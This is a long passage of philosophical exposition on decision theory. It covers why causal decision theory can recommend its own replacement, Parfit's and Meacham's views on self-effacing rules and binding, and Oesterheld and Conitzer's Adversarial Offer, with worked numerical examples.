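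Adopting a new rule earlier would not have helped, because the original code is as old as the agent, and any prediction based on it therefore rests on data from before the adoption. The agent might even pay to avoid the modification. If it were certain that the researcher would deploy the virus anyway, it would give up $49 million to remain able to pay the ransom, since the two payments would total $149 million and the virus would cost it $150 million.

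Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that supports different reasoning. The copy is an instance of the same agent facing the same question, so it will reach the same conclusion. If the agent decides to modify itself, the researcher will predict this, and the blackmail will never happen. Functional decision theory is an attempt to make this reasoning precise.

Causal decision theorists can reply that no act open to the agent would have prevented the blackmail. Other agents escape blackmail because of how their code was originally written, and this agent cannot change how its own was written. Schwarz discusses a different blackmail case, in which a single payment of $1 would save someone from ruin. He thinks the victim should obviously pay and calls the contrary advice insane.

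Both sides can agree that the designer should have built an agent that refuses. CDT would have recommended this because, before writing the code, the designer could affect everything the researcher would later read. The two sides disagree about whether the agent, once built, should act as the designer would have wanted. The case does show that the cut-off still matters after it has passed, because anyone who keeps an old copy of the code can use it to create new problems of this kind at any time.

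### Predictions made before the agent existed

Whatever a predictor could have known about a person before her birth is the counterpart of a program's original code. If the predictor made the prediction before she was born, as in Meacham's version of Newcomb's problem, binding herself to one-box never changes the probability that the opaque box contains the million. The commitment is therefore worth exactly $1,000 less than staying unbound, and at any point in her life CDT would recommend paying up to $1,000 to avoid it.

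CDT does not recommend its own replacement here, because adopting a new rule would gain nothing by CDT's standard. A critic therefore has to rely on the argument from riches.

Meacham uses the case to test a defence of standard decision theory. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue that rational agents who cannot bind themselves are exploited in some situations, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality. Their defence covers the agent who would have bound herself on Monday if she could, but not the agent whose predictor acted before she was born, because she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself to any strategy.

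### Satan's Apple

CDT can also fail to endorse itself in cases without a predictor. One example is *Satan's Apple*, which comes from Arntzenius and colleagues. In Meacham's version, Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts one of the halves in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered her every piece by the end of two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which has a utility of −10.

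Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others. Satan offers her the first piece. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled whether or not she takes this one, so taking it gains her 1/2. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, one more will not get her expelled, so taking it again gains her 1/2. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so under CDT she takes them all.

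The strategies she could follow have these utilities:

| Strategy | Utility |
|---|---|
| Decline every piece | 0 |
| Take the first 3 pieces, then stop | 7/8 |
| Take the first *n* pieces, then stop | 1 − 1/2ⁿ |
| Take every piece | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Eve follows CDT at every step and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece of the apple. Before the offers begin, CDT itself ranks taking only the first 100 pieces almost 10 units above taking every piece, so she would give up nearly that much to bind herself to stopping after 100.

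No strategy is best, because taking one more piece before stopping is always slightly better. Meacham therefore lets decision theory permit any option within some tiny margin of the upper limit, which here is 1. Stopping after enough pieces falls within that margin but taking every piece does not, so CDT fails to endorse itself. If Eve can bind herself each time Satan makes an offer, CDT permits her to commit to a finite number of pieces, and Meacham counts CDT as self-endorsing for agents who can do this.

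EDT fails in the same way as CDT, giving Eve the same advice, if she regards her choices as evidentially independent of one another. The failure can also arise without infinitely many decisions within two minutes. In another of Arntzenius and colleagues' puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of each day in Hell, God offers to add two more days in Heaven if the man stays another day. Each offer is worth accepting on its own, but a man who accepts them all spends eternity in Hell.

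Nobody makes infinitely many choices, but Arntzenius and colleagues regard a ban on infinite cases as a last resort, since it would restrict decision theory for no independent reason. They also reject the idea that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice in it is rational. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole sequences could not motivate anyone. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), Bartha, Barker and Hájek are less comfortable with this result. They point out that Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, yet repeated dominance reasoning leaves her in much the same position as someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

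## Whether advising its own replacement shows a theory to be false

Critics often move straight from the fact that CDT recommends another rule to the conclusion that CDT is mistaken. Written out in full, the argument is as follows:

1. For some agents who have stable values, update by conditionalisation and expect to follow CDT without lapses, CDT ranks a strategy that conflicts with CDT above the strategy of following it.
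2. The correct theory of rational choice would not do this for any such agent.
3. So CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the dispute is about the second premise. The first is hard to deny because, when the agent expects a predictor to examine her on Tuesday, CDT on Monday assigns an expected value of $990,000 to a one-boxing strategy and $11,000 to its own.

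The argument is appealing because, as Pettigrew points out, a theory about means to ends can itself be judged as a means. By CDT's own standard, another strategy is a better means than CDT for the agent in the first premise, and forgetting, changed values or an expected lapse cannot explain why.

Meacham makes the weaker claim that it is good for a rule to endorse itself from many perspectives, and that failing to do so is some reason to look for another rule. On this view, the argument shows only that CDT has a defect, which its other merits might outweigh. Some defenders of CDT reply that failing to endorse itself is not a defect.

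### Parfit's defence of self-effacing theories

The best-known defence of theories that advise against themselves is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit discusses the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's ultimate rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. On this theory, it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. Parfit calls a person who never does this "never self-denying" and argues that being such a person can be bad for you.

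In one of his examples, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver around would take him home for a large reward, which he can pay only when they arrive. The man is never self-denying, and paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he will not pay. He cannot lie convincingly, so the driver can tell. The driver would have taken a man who could be trusted to pay, but leaves this one in the desert for the night.

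Parfit denies that this counts against the Self-interest Theory, because the theory does not require the man to be never self-denying. Under the theory, his aim is to have a good life, and being rational is not a further aim. If he can make himself trustworthy and expects to benefit from it, the theory implies that it would be irrational not to do so. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor is not to blame.

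A causal decision theorist can say the same about Monday. CDT recommends that the agent bind herself to one-boxing, so if she can do this but doesn't, only her disobedience is to blame for the $979,000 she can expect to lose. But the comparison with the doctor does not apply to an agent who cannot bind herself, because she has not ignored any advice.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit next asks whether it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He answers with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open his safe and hand over the gold. Unless the robber gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting the man's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may well kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car to the police. If the man refuses,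 the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious.

The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some. He says he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the man says it is agony and asks him to continue. Threats are now useless, and the robber can only run away.

Parfit thinks that, on any plausible theory, it was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality" and uses it to reject the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to get rid of it. It would be irrational for the man to cure himself while the robber is in the house, but his acts are still irrational.

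David Gauthier objected that the crazy acts are useful, since they convince the robber that threats will not work. Parfit (2001) therefore changed the case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man's behaviour then makes no difference to the robber. Before the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in one's interests to have. This would make even these acts rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

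A critic of CDT can agree with Parfit about the manuscripts but deny that one-boxing is like burning them. The robber responds to the man's drugged state, and the man would be better off if he could be in that state without burning anything. A predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to which boxes the agent will take. If the predictor is accurate, committing to one-box and then taking both boxes would not get her the million.

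Parfit considers a related argument about nuclear deterrence. Gauthier claimed that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate if deterrence fails, because nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. David Lewis disagreed, and Parfit sides with Lewis. A policy of deterrence requires the intention, and the acts that result from it are unwelcome side effects. This description fits deterrence well, since the policy works only if nobody has to retaliate. It fits one-boxing less naturally, because one-boxing is what the predictor looks for and what successful one-boxers do.

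Another of Parfit's cases is closer to Newcomb's problem. Two people who cannot deceive each other live on a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he uses threats to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats and believes that ignoring them is rational. This change is sensible because threatening him is now pointless. Then the man with the bomb forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die.

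Unlike the man who took the drug, the former slave acts on a belief about what is rational. He also acts in the way that made his new disposition worth having. Parfit still thinks the former slave's refusal is irrational, because the former slave knows it will be disastrous for him and better for no one.

Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational. He later held that it was rational only if the agent still had reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit replies with a case in which ignoring threats once saved the former slave's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under Gauthier's revised principle, the man should still keep the coconut and die.

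Parfit suggests that Gauthier could limit his claim to dispositions that are still benefiting the agent when she acts. That would deal with the coconut case, but it would not support one-boxing. By Wednesday, the disposition to take one box has already done the agent all the good it can, and keeping it costs her $1,000.

### Whether CDT's recommendation supports the new rule

Some critics want to show that CDT is mistaken and also to use its recommendation of another rule as evidence for that rule. Parfit argues against this kind of inference, using an argument he credits in his later essay to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Parfit applies the argument to the Self-interest Theory, but it works equally well for CDT.

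The rule that CDT recommends adopting on Monday implies that it is rational to take one box on Wednesday. CDT implies that it is not, so at most one of them is correct. CDT's recommendation therefore gives the new rule no support, because the rule is wrong if CDT is correct, and a false theory's recommendation is not evidence for anything if CDT is wrong. Parfit adds that the argument works just as well if theories of rationality are never true but only better or worse justified.

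The inference also confuses practical reasons for holding a belief with reasons to think it true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. It would be worth acquiring this belief if one could, but the reward would not make it true. Likewise, CDT recommends the new rule on Monday because following it has better results, which is only a practical reason to adopt it.

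This objection does not affect the numbered argument, which does not include the claim that the new rule is correct. CDT's ranking appears there only as a fact about CDT, much as one might refute a theory by pointing out that it contradicts itself. To resist the argument, a causal decision theorist has to reject its second premise. Parfit rejects the corresponding premise about the Self-interest Theory. He sees no reason to assume that the truth must be simple, though he says it is natural to hope that the best theory of rationality would recommend believing it, because otherwise the truth would be "depressingly convoluted".

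### Criteria and procedures

Many defenders of CDT explain how a correct theory could recommend its own replacement by distinguishing a *criterion* from a *procedure*. A criterion specifies what makes an act rational, while a procedure is a way of reaching decisions. When CDT is taken as a criterion, an act is rational under CDT if no available alternative has effects with higher expected utility. It does not follow that people should decide by calculating expected utilities, or that they should build machines that do.

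The distinction is familiar from ethics. Consequentialism is the view that everyone should do whatever makes the outcome best. Parfit describes a world of "pure do-gooders", who always try to do this. They would rarely act on the strong desires that most happiness comes from, such as love for particular people or the wish to do one's own work well. There might be less happiness overall than if they had other motives. If so, consequentialism implies that they should have other motives.

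Human error is a common explanation for such advice, but not the only one. Someone who is bad at calculating consequences should follow simple rules, for example. But Parfit points out that the world of do-gooders might be worse even if everyone in it always did the best available act, because the bad effects would come from their disposition rather than their acts. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb's problem applies CDT without mistakes but loses the million because of how she is disposed to choose.

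The criterion applies both to binding oneself on Monday and to choosing boxes on Wednesday. Causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, stress that binding on Monday affects what goes into the box, while one-boxing on Wednesday does not. It is therefore consistent that binding meets the criterion and one-boxing does not.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, finds it peculiar that the agent should hope before the prediction that she will leave the $1,000 and hope afterwards that she will take it, even though she has learned nothing new about the act's likely consequences. A causal decision theorist would answer that what she can still influence has changed.

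Critics object that a criterion gives people no guidance if they ought to discard it. Someone who consults CDT on Monday and takes its advice will stop consulting it. From then on, CDT still classifies her choices as irrational but no longer helps her make them. But CDT did guide her on Monday, and that advice was worth $979,000 to her. The objection is stronger if she keeps consulting CDT, because on Wednesday it would recommend paying up to $1,000 to undo the commitment it recommended on Monday.

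The critic might add that no theory should demand the impossible, and that the agent cannot satisfy CDT on both days. By CDT's standard, she will choose irrationally on Wednesday if she becomes a one-boxer on Monday, and she acts irrationally on Monday if she does not.

Parfit considers a similar objection to the Self-interest Theory, using the example of Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. This desire is good for her overall, because her work would bore her without it, but it sometimes makes her work until she is exhausted and depressed. By her own theory, she is then acting irrationally, and she could avoid this only by weakening the desire, which would also be irrational. Parfit replies that the man facing the robber cannot avoid irrationality either. He would be irrational not to take the drug, but if he takes it, he will act irrationally. If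 such cases are possible, an acceptable theory can imply that someone will act irrationally whatever he does. Parfit also thinks that Kate can call some of her acts irrational without thinking that she is an irrational person.

Another objection concerns an agent who can rewrite her decision procedure whenever she likes. Most people cannot do this, so it is unsurprising if their habits do not match the correct criterion. But if this agent decides by CDT, she will replace CDT as soon as she expects to meet a predictor who has not yet collected data about her. Critics argue that she needs a procedure she can keep, and that a theory of ideal rationality ought to describe one.

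Defenders can grant that CDT is the wrong procedure for this agent and still maintain that it is the right criterion. The two sides would then agree about what she should do on Monday and what kind of agent a designer should build. They would still disagree about how many boxes an agent should take if she reaches Wednesday without having bound herself or changed her rule. CDT recommends taking two. The distinction between criterion and procedure explains how CDT could be correct even though it recommends a different procedure, but it is not an argument for taking two boxes.

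### The conflict with causal dominance

Anyone who accepts the second premise must deny that a true theory can both respect causal dominance in every choice and, on Monday, rank strategies by expected payoff. Such a theory would recommend two-boxing on Wednesday but rank one-boxing higher on Monday, because one-boxing has the larger expected payoff. It would therefore rank a rival strategy above its own, and by the second premise it would be false.

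This reasoning applies to every theory that respects causal dominance and prefers the larger sum on Monday, not just to CDT. Hardly anyone would give up the preference for the larger sum, so one has to reject either causal dominance or the second premise.

A critic will say that causal dominance is the principle to give up, because an agent who could choose on Monday whether to obey it on Wednesday would choose not to. A causal decision theorist will reply that the principle can be true even though it is bad to be disposed to follow it. She may be more confident that it is irrational to turn down $1,000 than of any general claim about what a correct theory would recommend. If so, she can reverse the argument and conclude that the correct theory sometimes advises its own replacement. The argument from self-endorsement is therefore unlikely to persuade someone who already finds causal dominance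 compelling.

### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory by blaming certain bad results on an inability to bind oneself. Their defence is narrower than Parfit's. Meacham draws from their discussion what he calls the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He reports that all three confirmed this reading of their view.

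The principle works only if binding oneself is an extra act, like signing a contract, and not just strength of will. Suppose an agent could reliably carry out any plan she made. If she followed CDT throughout, she would carry out only plans that CDT approved of at every step, so her results would be the same as before. Carrying out any other plan would mean she was no longer following CDT.

The Binding Principle would restore CDT's self-endorsement. If the agent can bind herself on Monday, CDT recommends that she bind herself to one-boxing. CDT ranks no strategy higher, so it endorses itself. It fails to endorse itself only if she cannot bind herself, and under the principle that failure does not count. The same is true of Eve and Satan's Apple, and of EDT with transparent boxes, as long as the agent can bind herself before she looks inside them.

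The principle would also excuse some strange behaviour. Meacham discusses a version of *Death in Damascus*, due to Reed Richter, in which the man starts halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from either. He is tired, hungry and thirsty, and night falls in five hours. If he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so CDT has him turn back. The same thing happens when he walks towards Damascus. He goes back and forth for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city at the start and walk straight there.

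### Why Meacham rejects the principle

The principle needs a restriction. Elga pointed out that it would excuse a rule that tells people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to *minimise* it if they cannot. Nobody would excuse this rule just because its terrible advice affects only people who cannot bind themselves. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts, which excludes Elga's example. But the example also makes it less obvious why a rule's good advice to people who can bind themselves should excuse its bad advice to people who cannot.

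Meacham's main objection is that adding binding acts to a problem makes it a different problem. He compares the appeal to binding acts with an earlier defence of CDT that relied on *mixed acts*, in which an agent lets a chance device choose for her. In the original *Death in Damascus*, the man is almost certain to die. If he can toss a coin whose result Death cannot predict, his chance of survival is 50%. The coin makes him much better off, but this does not show whether CDT gives good advice to a man without one. Similarly, the fact that people would do well if they could bind themselves does not defend CDT's advice to people who cannot.

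Greene makes a similar point with a different ability. Suppose the stranded man could charm any driver into rescuing him. He would then get home even if he followed CDT and the driver expected him not to pay. By the reasoning behind the Binding Principle, his real problem in the original case would be a lack of charm. Greene thinks the simpler explanation is that the driver leaves him there because he would not pay once he got home.

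Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a theory if no decision rule could avoid it without binding. But he constructs a rule that can, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent chooses the acts she would have wanted to bind herself to. Rules proposed by Gauthier, Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen also avoid some of these results, at least for people who have made plans in advance. Since other rules do better without binding, Meacham concludes that the inability to bind oneself does not excuse CDT's bad results.

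This objection is more convincing in some cases than in others. In Newcomb's problem, a different rule gets the agent the million only if she is already disposed to follow it when the predictor examines her. If she reaches Wednesday as a two-boxer, nothing she does will change what is in the box, so a causal decision theorist can say that her rule gives her the best advice still available. This defense doesn't apply to the man in the desert. He could reach a city within an hour or so by walking in one direction, and he stays in the desert only because he reconsiders at every step.

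Eve's case is similar, since she could stop taking pieces of apple at any time. Arntzenius and colleagues reply by imagining that a separate adviser decides about each piece. Every adviser wants what is best for Eve, but none can influence the others, so each should tell her to take his piece. Eve is expelled from Eden even though no adviser has made a mistake. The analogy treats Eve's later choices as if other people made them, which philosophers who think she should stick to a plan to stop would not accept. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek also consider two possible solutions to such cases, binding and accounts of how an agent's beliefs change while she deliberates, but they allow that both may fail.

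Having rejected the Binding Principle, Meacham counts CDT's failures to endorse itself as real defects, but he does not conclude that CDT is false. He says some form of standard decision theory might still be the most plausible overall, because the alternatives also give counterintuitive advice. For example, cohesive decision theory would recommend that the drinker who enjoys the atmosphere at his local bar go there for the evening, even though he believes he will probably start drinking when he arrives.

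## An expected loss in a single choice: the Adversarial Offer

Causal decision theorists excuse the poor results of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem by saying that they chose the best of the poor options the predictor gave them. They can add that the followers of any theory will do badly somewhere. For example, if an eccentric pays people just for using a rival theory, that theory's followers end up richer than everyone else. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that a theory should not be faulted for doing worse in such a case.

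A loss is harder to excuse when the agent could have avoided it by declining a deal. Such a loss would also matter more in practice. Hardly anyone will ever face Newcomb's problem, so a person might keep using CDT because two-boxing is unlikely to cost her anything. But if CDT's followers buy things at a predictable loss, other people have a reason to seek them out and sell to them.

### Death in Damascus and unstable choices

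Oesterheld and Conitzer's case resembles *Death in Damascus*, in which a man chooses between Damascus and Aleppo and hopes to avoid Death, who has predicted his choice. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, gives survival a utility of 100 and death 0. CDT then values staying in Damascus at 100 times the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo, and going to Aleppo at 100 times his credence that Death will be in Damascus. If he starts out 70% confident that Death will be in Aleppo, staying is worth 70 and going to Aleppo 30.

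But the ranking reverses once he decides. If he thinks Death never makes a mistake, deciding to stay makes staying worth 0 and leaving worth 100, and deciding to leave does the opposite. Philosophers call this *decision instability*. EDT treats each act as evidence from the start, so it values both at 0 and is indifferent between them.

The instability does this man no harm, because he expects to die in either city. It becomes harmful when there is also a safe option, such as keeping one's money.

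### The offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each. A buyer may purchase one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer's utility is proportional to money, and he has no way of choosing at random that she cannot predict. His profit or loss is as follows:

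| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that the seller failed to predict the purchase and so put $3 inside. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He pays $1 for it, so the seller expects to gain $0.25. By the same calculation, EDT recommends declining.

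CDT uses the credences that the buyer has before he takes his own choice into account. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be his credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. They sum to 1. Box 1 holds $3 unless she predicted that he would buy it, so his credence that it holds the money is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2, it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. The two add up to

(*p*₀ + *p*₂) + (*p*₀ + *p*₁) = 1 + *p*₀,

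which cannot be less than 1. At least one of the boxes must therefore have a probability of 1/2 or more of holding the money, and CDT values buying that box at no less than

1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Declining is worth nothing, so CDT recommends a purchase.

Suppose the buyer's credences about what the seller predicted are 0.6 for box 1, 0.3 for box 2 and 0.1 for no purchase. His expected gain is 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20 from buying box 1 and 0.7 × $3 − $1 = $1.10 from buying box 2, so he buys box 2. Once he has paid, he realises that the seller probably predicted this and that his box is worth only $0.75 on average. Expecting to decline would not help him either, because the more confident he is that the seller predicted no purchase, the more confident he is that both boxes contain $3.

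In an online exchange titled *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, a reader suggested that a follower of CDT would notice that his box is worth only $0.75 and refuse to pay $1 for it. Oesterheld replied that $0.75 is the expected content of a box *given that one takes it*, and that CDT does not condition on the act.

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that he did badly because of his options, since he could not have had the million by choosing otherwise. This defence is weaker in the Adversarial Offer, because a buyer who finds his box empty could have kept his dollar or made $2 on the other box.

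On the other hand, a friend who had looked inside the boxes would never advise the buyer to decline, because at least one box always holds $3. CDT is correct that a profitable purchase is available. But however the buyer tries to pick out the profitable box, the seller has probably anticipated his choice.

### How accurate the seller has to be

Three dollars is a suitable prize for a seller who is right 75% of the time, but a less accurate seller can offer a smaller one. Suppose that she is right with probability 1/2 + *e*, and let *X* be the prize. The buyer thinks that at least one box has an even chance of holding it, so he will buy if *X*/2 is more than $1, that is, if *X* is more than $2. The box he buys actually holds the prize with probability 1/2 − *e*, so the seller makes a profit if (1/2 − *e*) × *X* is less than $1. Both conditions hold when *X* lies between

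$2 and $2/(1 − 2*e*).

If the seller predicts correctly 55% of the time, *e* is 0.05 and the upper limit on the prize is about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, CDT values one of the boxes at $0.05 or more after subtracting the $1 price. The box the buyer takes is worth 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945, so he loses 5.5 cents on average. A thousand such sales would earn the seller about $55.

A seller who guesses at random which box a CDT buyer will take is right half the time, so any skill at predicting better than chance is enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program that predicts its opponents' moves had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

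### Whether a follower of CDT can be unpredictable

A causal decision theorist might answer that nobody can predict a person who really follows CDT, because following it includes outthinking the seller or acting erratically enough to defeat her. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller could perfectly predict any deterministic computer program whose source code she had read. The answer would therefore imply that no such program could follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory.

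Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT but argues that a version of Newcomb's problem could really happen with a moderately accurate predictor, who would need only ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose. In Neal's view, near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. The Adversarial Offer also needs only moderate accuracy, but it gives people a stronger reason to be unpredictable. A buyer's best purchase is always the one the seller did not expect, whereas two-boxing in Newcomb's problem pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor expects.

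If the seller relies on a simulation, the buyer might wonder whether he is the simulation. The same thought can lead a follower of CDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but it is less useful here. In a variant described by Cooper and colleagues, the predictor puts $3 in the box that the simulated agent leaves behind, or in a random box if the simulated agent takes neither. If the real agent and the simulation always choose alike, the best policy is to take neither box, but CDT does not lead the agent to that policy. If she is the real agent, she would rather take the box she thinks the simulation is less likely to take than take neither. If she is the simulation and expects the real agent to take neither, her choice makes no difference. Cooper and colleagues conclude that their approach works only if the two agents randomise independently.

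Some defenders might instead say that CDT is not meant for such cases and should not be judged by them. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that many decision theorists will accept this, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. They add that people would still want a theory for predictable agents, including artificial ones whose behaviour depends on a known program.

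Unpredictability does remove the loss for a buyer who has it. The easiest way to get it would be to toss a coin.

### Dicing with Death

A buyer who lets a fair coin choose his box will find $3 in it at least half the time, if the seller cannot predict how the coin will land. He then gains at least $0.50 on average instead of losing $0.25. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer the coin, because the expected value of tossing it is the average of the values of the two boxes, which cannot be higher than the value of the better one. If the two boxes tie, CDT permits him to toss the coin, but it also permits him to take the box that comes first alphabetically, and a seller who knows this habit will profit from it. The tie may also disappear if the seller always adds an extra cent to one of the boxes.

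The philosopher Arif Ahmed made the point vivid in 2014 with a case called *Dicing with Death*. It is the same as *Death in Damascus*, except that a merchant offers to toss a coin for a small fee and send the man to one city or the other. Death cannot predict how the coin will land. In the version given by Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, survival is worth 10 units. Let *q* be the man's credence that Death is in Damascus. The options then have these causal values:

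- going to Aleppo: 10*q*;
- staying in Damascus: 10 − 10*q*;
- paying for the coin: 5 minus the fee.

The first two values sum to 10, so one of them is always at least 5. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the coin, however small the fee. If Death is right 99% of the time, people who choose a city for themselves survive 1% of the time, while people who buy the coin toss survive half the time.

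Lu accepts the calculation but defends CDT's refusal. If the man can reason himself into a state in which he is equally likely to go to either city, he can already randomize for free and should not pay for a coin. If he cannot, Lu doubts that the story is coherent. Lu argues that Death could not learn the man's habits from past encounters, since nobody has a history of such encounters, and that a simulation of his reasoning would stop at the point where the two cities look equally good. Lu also doubts that Death could tell how the man will choose if the man himself cannot.

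The obvious reply is that people can have habits they are unaware of. An observer could know that someone always breaks ties in favour of the first option mentioned, even if that person does not know it. A program's tie-breaking rule is written in its code.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots, and the kicker has a device that makes her kick left or right at random but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches her muscles until she strikes the ball, she should obviously use the device. In the other case, the goalkeeper picks a side when he walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the device would then give her only a scar, and that *Dicing with Death* is like this second case. But if the goalkeeper's record remains 99% when he chooses this way, kickers who pick their own side score 1% of the time, while those who use the device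 score half the time. Someone who would buy the coin from the merchant will also want the device, so the comparison repeats the disagreement about Newcomb's problem without settling it.

Solomon defends indifference to a free coin in a different way. If the man goes to Aleppo, he is certain either to die or to survive, depending on what Death has already written down. If he uses the coin, his chance of death is 50% in either case. The coin therefore makes him safer if Death is in Aleppo and less safe if Death is in Damascus. When he thinks the two are equally likely, these effects cancel out. This accurately describes the coin's value under CDT, but it leaves out what the man knows about everyone else who relied on their own choice.

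### Sellers who punish randomising

A buyer who tosses a coin whenever he is indifferent would make money from the original offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise. She profits from any sale, but she may not make one, because the buyer may suspect that she expects a coin toss and has left the boxes empty. CDT will then advise him to keep his dollar.

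Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a more effective seller, who fills the boxes as usual but watches how the buyer chooses. If she sees him toss a coin, she removes the money. Randomising now *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT values it at about −$1 and rules it out. The buyer faces the original offer again, and CDT recommends picking a box, which loses him $0.25 on average. If he tries to randomise in his head, for instance with a counting rhyme, the seller would have to read his brain activity, which they think is no less realistic than predicting his choice.

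A coin therefore removes the loss only for buyers who have one, decide to use it and meet a seller who cannot tell. Meacham's objection to mixed acts applies to a buyer without a coin, because adding a coin changes the problem.

### Revising one's credences while deliberating

The derivation of the $0.50 profit uses the credences that the buyer has before he deliberates. Many causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, think that he should not act on these. As he begins to favour one box, he learns something about what the seller probably predicted, and he should take this into account before he decides. Solomon describes the procedure as a loop:

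1. Calculate the expected utility of each option.
2. Become somewhat more confident of choosing the option that is currently best.
3. Revise one's credences about the world to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose that the seller always predicts a purchase, so her only possible mistake is to name the wrong box. The buyer begins 80% confident that he will take box 1. His credence that she predicted box 1 is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. This makes box 1 worth 0.35 × $3 − $1 = $0.05 to him, and box 2 worth 0.65 × $3 − $1 = $0.95. He shifts towards box 2, which raises the value of box 1 and lowers that of box 2. If he adjusts in small enough steps, he ends up thinking he is equally likely to take either box, and each is then worth $0.50. Declining is worth nothing throughout, so he comes to reject it.

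According to Joyce, the buyer may now pick either box, using any tie-breaker he likes. If the seller can foresee the result with 75% accuracy, the buyer still loses $0.25 on average, because deliberating has changed his opinion of the boxes but has not made him harder to predict. William Harper, by contrast, held that only the even mixture is rational, so the buyer must choose each box with probability 1/2. This removes the loss if the buyer can randomize in this way and the seller cannot detect or foresee the outcome.

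*Functional Decision Theory* raises a similar objection to Joyce's procedure, using a version of *Death in Damascus* in which leaving the city costs the man $1,000. If he values his life at $1,000,000, he settles on a credence of 50.05% that he will stay. About half the time, he pays $1,000 to flee to the city where Death is waiting. If someone then offers him a truly random coin for $1, he declines because he calculates that choosing either city is as good as using the coin and costs $1 less.

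Schwarz takes a stricter view than Joyce. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, his reply to Oesterheld and Conitzer, he requires that an option maximise expected utility *at the time of choice*, when the agent knows that she is choosing it. No option in the Adversarial Offer passes this test. The buyer should therefore remain undecided, and if the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit.

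Indecision is not stable either if the seller can foresee how it will end. The buyer expects to lose $0.25 however it ends, yet each box appears to be worth $0.50 when he considers choosing it now. Schwarz says such a problem has no equilibrium. He finds declining intuitively better than buying, though he can also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options here. The idea that buying a box is right has no appeal for him.

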